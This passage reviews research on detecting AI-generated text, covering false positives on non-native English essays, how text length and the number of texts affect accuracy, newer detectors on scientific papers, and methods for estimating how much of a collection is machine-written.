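In the best-known case of such an error, Weixin Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors in 2023 on 91 essays that non-native speakers had written for the TOEFL, an English test. According to Schnell, the detectors wrongly flagged 61.3% of the essays on average, and all seven flagged the same 18. The detectors were almost perfect on essays by American eighth-graders, according to *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025). Liang and colleagues traced much of the problem to low perplexity, which means that a language model can easily predict the words. When ChatGPT enriched the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays, the false positive rate fell to 11.6%. Simplifying the vocabulary of the eighth-graders' essays raised their false positive rate.

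The experiment was small, and the two groups differed in age and task as well as in language. Later evidence is mixed. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026) reports that Stowe and colleagues found in 2026 that essays by learners of English were flagged more often across sixteen systems. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) notes that the detection company Turnitin, which has an interest in the answer, reported a significant gap only for texts under 300 words. The same paper found only anecdotal evidence for autistic writers. *BAID* (2025) provides texts for testing other possible biases, including those related to dialect, age and disability.

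*Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) tested 13 detectors on 135,389 academic manuscripts by non-native English speakers and on versions of the same manuscripts corrected by native-speaking editors. On manuscripts from before ChatGPT, false positive rates ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the detector. Editing lowered the rate for MAGE from 16.7% to 7.6% but raised it for Fast-DetectGPT from 25.2% to 31.6%. That increase would not be expected if detectors simply penalized non-native English. The study has no manuscripts by native speakers, so it can't measure the gap between native and non-native writers. A false positive rate near 0% also doesn't prove that a detector is good, because a detector that never flags anything has a rate of 0%.

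The clearest evidence that detectors need not be biased against non-native writers is a 2024 study by Jiang and colleagues, which Schnell compares with Liang's. They built detectors for essays from the GRE, a graduate school admissions test. These separated human essays from ChatGPT's almost perfectly and put non-native writers at no disadvantage. Near-perfect separation is possible only if TV is close to 1, so the non-native writers' essays, as a group, cannot have been close to ChatGPT's on that task. This counts against Garland's view that overlap explains the 2023 result, and suggests that the detectors of the time relied on the wrong feature. The study doesn't show whether the same holds for newer models, or for students who ask a model to imitate their own writing.

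## What the experiments show

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues also tested their claim on real text, using 500 news articles from the XSum dataset and 500 Wikipedia paragraphs from the SQuAD dataset. They gave a language model the first 50 tokens of each and had it write a continuation. The basic comparisons used GPT-2, and other tests used GPT-3.5 Turbo and three of Meta's Llama models, the largest being Llama-2-70B. These models are now old, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

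### The 2023 results

In its first experiment, *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* estimated the total variation distance between human and machine text from the frequencies of word sequences, and converted it into the AUROC of the best possible detector. The AUROC rose from 0.58 for single words to 0.97 for sequences of six words. Three simple classifiers trained on word counts also did better on longer passages.

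In the second experiment, a simple classifier's AUROC rose from 0.73 to 0.97 when it received two texts from the same source instead of one. This is the paper's only comparison of human and machine writing that increases the number of separate texts.

The third experiment used three ready-made detectors, two from OpenAI and one called ZeroGPT. (The abstract names GPTZero, which is a different product.) Their AUROC rose from about 0.5 on the shortest texts to about 0.9 on the longest. Automatically rewording the machine text lowered performance by about 15%, but performance still rose with length. The loss was smaller when the classifier judged texts in pairs.

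An appendix applies the same idea to other classes of text. The best possible AUROC from a single word was 0.585 for telling positive film reviews from negative ones, and 0.597 for telling fake news from real news. Ordinary classifiers scored above 0.8 on whole reviews and about 0.9 on whole news articles. When the researchers removed sentences from the reviews at random, the scores fell but stayed above 0.7. These tests illustrate how weak clues add up, but they don't compare human with machine writing, so they provide no evidence about the distance between m and h.

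### How far those numbers can be trusted

The objections in this part are original analysis, not published criticism of the paper.

The 0.97 figure for six-word sequences is probably much too high. Suppose that humans and a machine both pick phrases at random from the same million equally likely ones, so the true TV is 0. If a researcher collects 1,000 phrases from each, the two sets will have only about one phrase in common. The TV calculated from the observed frequencies will then be about 0.999, and a detector will appear nearly perfect.

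Most six-word sequences in 500 passages likewise occur only once, while single words recur often. The bias therefore grows with the length of the sequence, and would produce a rising curve even if the machine wrote exactly as humans do. Chakraborty and colleagues don't report a check for this, such as splitting the human passages in half and confirming that the estimated TV between the halves is close to zero. Some rise was certain even without the bias, because a six-word sequence contains all the evidence in its first word.

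The result for pairs of texts is also hard to explain by the second text alone. If the classifier's scores for human and machine texts follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.73 means that the curves' centers are 0.87 standard deviations apart. Adding the scores of two independent texts would multiply this separation by √2, which would raise the AUROC to only 0.81, and reaching 0.97 would take ten texts.

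Other score distributions could raise the AUROC, but not by enough. If 0.73 were the best possible AUROC for one text, TV could be at most 0.46, since the best AUROC is at least (1 + TV)/2. Two independent texts would then have a joint TV of at most 1 − 0.54² = 0.71, so their AUROC could be at most 0.96. Either the classifier for pairs extracted more information from each text than the classifier for single texts, or the test was too easy.

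I would not take 0.97 as a measure of how much a second text helps detection, because pairing may have raised the score in two other ways. It provides many more training examples, since 500 texts can form 124,750 pairs. And if the researchers formed the pairs before dividing them at random, the same text would appear in both training and test pairs, so the classifier could learn to recognize the text itself. With 30% of all possible pairs in the training set, each text would appear there about 150 times. Chakraborty and colleagues mention using only 30% of the pairs, but not how they separated training from testing.

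The results for ready-made detectors avoid both problems and are the most convincing in the paper. Longer texts were easier to classify, which is not quite what Theorem 1 predicts, because n in the theorem is the number of independent samples and a longer text is still one text. The spelling example showed that extra length can add no evidence. A detector may also do badly on short texts because its developers trained it on long ones, in which case an AUROC of 0.5 doesn't mean that the short texts contain no evidence.

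### Detection by length in newer tests

Newer studies often report the true positive rate at a fixed, low false positive rate, which is closer to what a school or publisher needs to know. *Beyond Fixed-Context Likelihood* (2026) isolates the effect of length by cutting the same texts, about 8,800 human and 8,100 machine, to 64, 128 and 256 tokens. Averaged over three benchmarks, the AUROC and the true positive rate at 5% false positives of the paper's own detector both rose with length.

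Janga and Zhan (2026), in *How Short Is Too Short?*, tested even shorter passages from Wikipedia, news articles and product reviews. The machine text came from two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. They set a separate threshold for each length, aiming for a 5% false positive rate. The table shows the share of machine passages caught by Binoculars and by a simpler detector. Binoculars compares two language models' scores for a text, while the simpler detector uses the probability one model assigns to it.

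| Length in tokens | Binoculars | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.5% | 3.7% |
| 20 | 13.0% | 5.1% |
| 50 | 21.6% | 9.7% |
| 100 | 29.3% | 20.8% |
| 200 | 59.1% | 36.3% |

At 10 tokens, the log-likelihood detector does no better than flagging texts at random. Part of the jump at 200 tokens comes from a change in the mix of texts, because few of the news articles were that long. Giving the three kinds of text equal weight lowers the last figure for Binoculars to about 54%.

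Between 20 and 200 tokens, lengthening the text seems to have helped detection much as adding independent samples would. If the Binoculars scores for human and AI text followed bell curves of equal width, the rates in this test would imply that the centers were about 0.6 standard deviations apart at 20 tokens and 1.7 at 200. That is roughly a threefold increase, close to the factor of √10, or about 3.2, expected from ten times as many independent samples. The calculation is rough because the real scores are skewed.

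Janga and Zhan estimate that the log-likelihood detector would need about 1,100 tokens to catch 80% of machine passages. In their formula, the required length grows with the inverse square of the gap between the average scores of human and machine passages. This resembles the 1/δ² rule, but it counts tokens within one passage and applies to one detector instead of the best possible one. The formula also assumes that the gap per token doesn't change with length, but in their data it did.

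Length affects false positives too. A Binoculars threshold chosen for 200-token passages flagged 29.4% of human passages of 10 tokens. Ozaman (2026), in *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?*, found a similar problem in Kazakh, where a detector at its default threshold flagged 26.9% of 50-word human excerpts. Training the detector partly on short excerpts and fitting a threshold to each length reduced this to 1.3%, while it still caught 67.3% of the machine excerpts.

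The model that wrote a text can affect detection as much as the text's length. With the same adjustments, Ozaman's detector caught 98.7% of full outputs from models like those in its training data, but only 45.9% and 61.3% from two models built for Kazakh, whose output was short and close to human Kazakh. Geng and Poibeau cite a benchmark on which Binoculars had an AUROC of 0.55 for text by Claude, but at least 0.88 for several other models.

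The strongest recent results come from detectors trained for a particular kind of writing. Huang, Pruthi and Dhingra (2026), in *SnapJudge*, took scientific papers from before 2022, removed a passage from each, and asked a language model to write the missing passage in the style of the paper. They used 15 models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, their detector caught 92% of the mathematical proofs and 93% of the prose written by the five most advanced models, while Binoculars caught almost none. Their detector works from an image of the page, so it can also use the layout of formulas.

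Huang and colleagues also tested Pangram 4, a leading commercial detector. Its developer reports that it catches over 99% of machine text with 0.004% false positives, in an evaluation that left out mathematical prompts. On text extracted from the papers, Pangram caught 69% of machine prose and 32% of machine proofs when judged by its own labels. Resetting its threshold to 0.1% false positives raised these figures to 87% and 66%. Pangram did especially badly on short passages, while the researchers' detectors stayed accurate below 100 words.

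These results bear on the premise that better models bring TV toward zero. A detector's true positive rate can't exceed its false positive rate plus TV, so catching 92% of machine proofs with 0.1% false positives implies a TV of about 0.92 or more, apart from sampling error. This is much sounder evidence than counting word sequences, because an imperfect detector tested on new texts underestimates TV rather than overestimating it. For this kind of writing, at least, the TV for advanced models was far above the 0.1 that Chakraborty and colleagues used as their hard case, and a single passage was usually enough for detection.

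But this test didn't include attempts to evade detection, and a detector may do worse on text from a model that wasn't in its training data. When the researchers left one model at a time out of the training data, a smaller version of their detector caught 81% of that model's proofs on average, down from 88%. Light use of AI is even harder to classify. The detectors flagged 17% to 42% of peer reviews that people wrote and an AI then polished, even at a threshold with only 0.005% false positives.

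### A regularity in long machine text

*Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers* (Mudireddy, Bell and Mudumbai, 2025) proves that the perplexity of machine text becomes predictable as the text gets longer. This is another reason to expect long machine text to be recognizable, at least to someone with access to the model that wrote it.

The "surprise" of a token is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave it, and the average surprise over a text is the logarithm of the text's perplexity. The entropy at each step is the expected surprise across all candidate tokens, weighted by their probabilities. A particular token may be more or less surprising than that, but the differences average out over a long text, so the log-perplexity converges to the average entropy.

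This result doesn't require the tokens to be independent, because the expected difference between surprise and entropy at the next step is zero whatever the model has already written. It therefore avoids the assumption that makes Theorem 1 hard to apply within a single document.

In experiments with GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B, text from each model stayed close to the predicted value. An article from *Harper's Magazine* was several standard deviations more surprising to Llama than predicted. Mudireddy and colleagues think 1,000 tokens are enough to tell such text from Llama's own. But text by ChatGPT o1 Pro deviated in the same way, so the test may identify the output of one known model but doesn't distinguish humans from machines in general. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that human text will deviate, since an author's text would fit the pattern if a model imitated that author perfectly.

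### Judging several texts from one source

Collecting more short social media posts should make detection much more accurate. Binoculars caught only 13% of 20-token machine passages at a false positive rate near 5%. But with the bell curves assumed above, about 60 independent posts of that length would bring both error rates down to 1%. This calculation also assumes that the writing from every human account resembles average human writing, but individual people's writing often doesn't.

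If a platform flags an account the first time a detector flags one of its posts, a human account with 100 posts has a 63% chance of being wrongly flagged, even with a false positive rate of 1% per post. *Online Detection of LLM-Generated Texts via Sequential Hypothesis Testing by Betting* (Chen and Wang, 2024) addresses this problem with a betting scheme.

The algorithm starts with an imaginary stake of 1. For each new post, it draws a text from a pool of human writing, scores both texts with an existing detector, and bets on how the scores will differ, based on earlier posts. The platform flags the account if the stake reaches 100. If the account's posts have the same average score as the pool, no betting strategy can make money on average, and the chance that the stake ever reaches 100 is at most 1%. The platform can therefore check after every post without raising the overall false positive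 rate above 1%.

Chen and Wang tested this on real news about the 2024 Olympics and fake versions written by Gemini 1.5 and PaLM 2. With the best detectors, the algorithm needed about 100 texts on average to identify a machine if it was given certain properties of the detector's scores in advance. With most detectors, it needed around 300 if it had to estimate these properties from the first few texts.

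Those numbers partly reflect how conservative the method is. An ordinary statistical test on the same material usually detected the machine from its first batch, even with batches of only 25 texts, but it could raise too many false alarms on human sources.

The human Olympic news also scored differently from the pool of XSum articles. Chen and Wang therefore had to make the algorithm ignore differences below a chosen margin. The algorithm will eventually flag human accounts that merely differ from the pool if the margin is too small, and may miss machines if it is too large. Their guarantee on detection time also assumes that posts are independent.

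The method in *Detecting Machine-Generated Texts by Multi-Population Aware Optimization for Maximum Mean Discrepancy* (2024) compares a group of suspect texts with a group of human texts. It adds up the average similarity between texts within each group and subtracts twice the average similarity between texts from different groups. The result is zero on average if both groups come from the same distribution. Training selects a measure of similarity that makes the result large relative to its random variation when the groups differ. A difference in topic could also produce a large value, so the human texts need to closely match the suspect ones.

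### Measuring the share of machine text in a collection

Someone who wants to know how much of a collection is machine-written doesn't need a reliable verdict on any single text. Suppose a detector has a true positive rate t and a false positive rate f, and a share s of the collection comes from machines. The detector will flag a share st + (1 − s)f, so

s = (share flagged − f) / (t − f).

Huang and colleagues ran one of their detectors on one proof and one prose passage from each of a set of papers in the arXiv repository. In mathematics, the detector flagged almost nothing from before 2023, but by August 2026 it was flagging 17.6% of the proofs and 23.1% of the prose passages. They set the threshold for a false positive rate of 0.01%, so very few of these flags should be false alarms.

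These figures count only flagged passages, so they omit AI-written passages that the detector missed. In tests on the five most advanced models, the same detector at the same threshold caught about 92% of machine prose and 85% of machine proofs. Putting these rates into the formula raises the estimates to about 25% of prose and 21% of proofs. The correction is accurate only if mathematicians use AI as the test did. Some of the flagged passages may be human drafts that an AI rewrote.

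Even a very weak detector can estimate the share of machine-generated texts in a large enough collection. If its true positive rate is 55% and its false positive rate is 45%, the estimate is accurate to within about 10 percentage points with 10,000 texts and to within 1 point with a million. Halving the gap between the two rates quadruples the number of texts needed, as with the 1/δ² rule.

However, adding more texts doesn't correct a wrong value of f. If this weak detector's false positive rate is 46% rather than 45%, a collection of any size with no machine text will appear to be 10% machine-written. The same one-point error would shift the estimate by only about one point with a detector that catches 92% of machine text and has almost no false positives.

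Geng and Poibeau expect people to pick up writing habits from the models they use, so the false positive rate may also change over time. The rate is hard to measure on recent writing because nobody can be sure that text posted online since 2022 was written entirely by humans.
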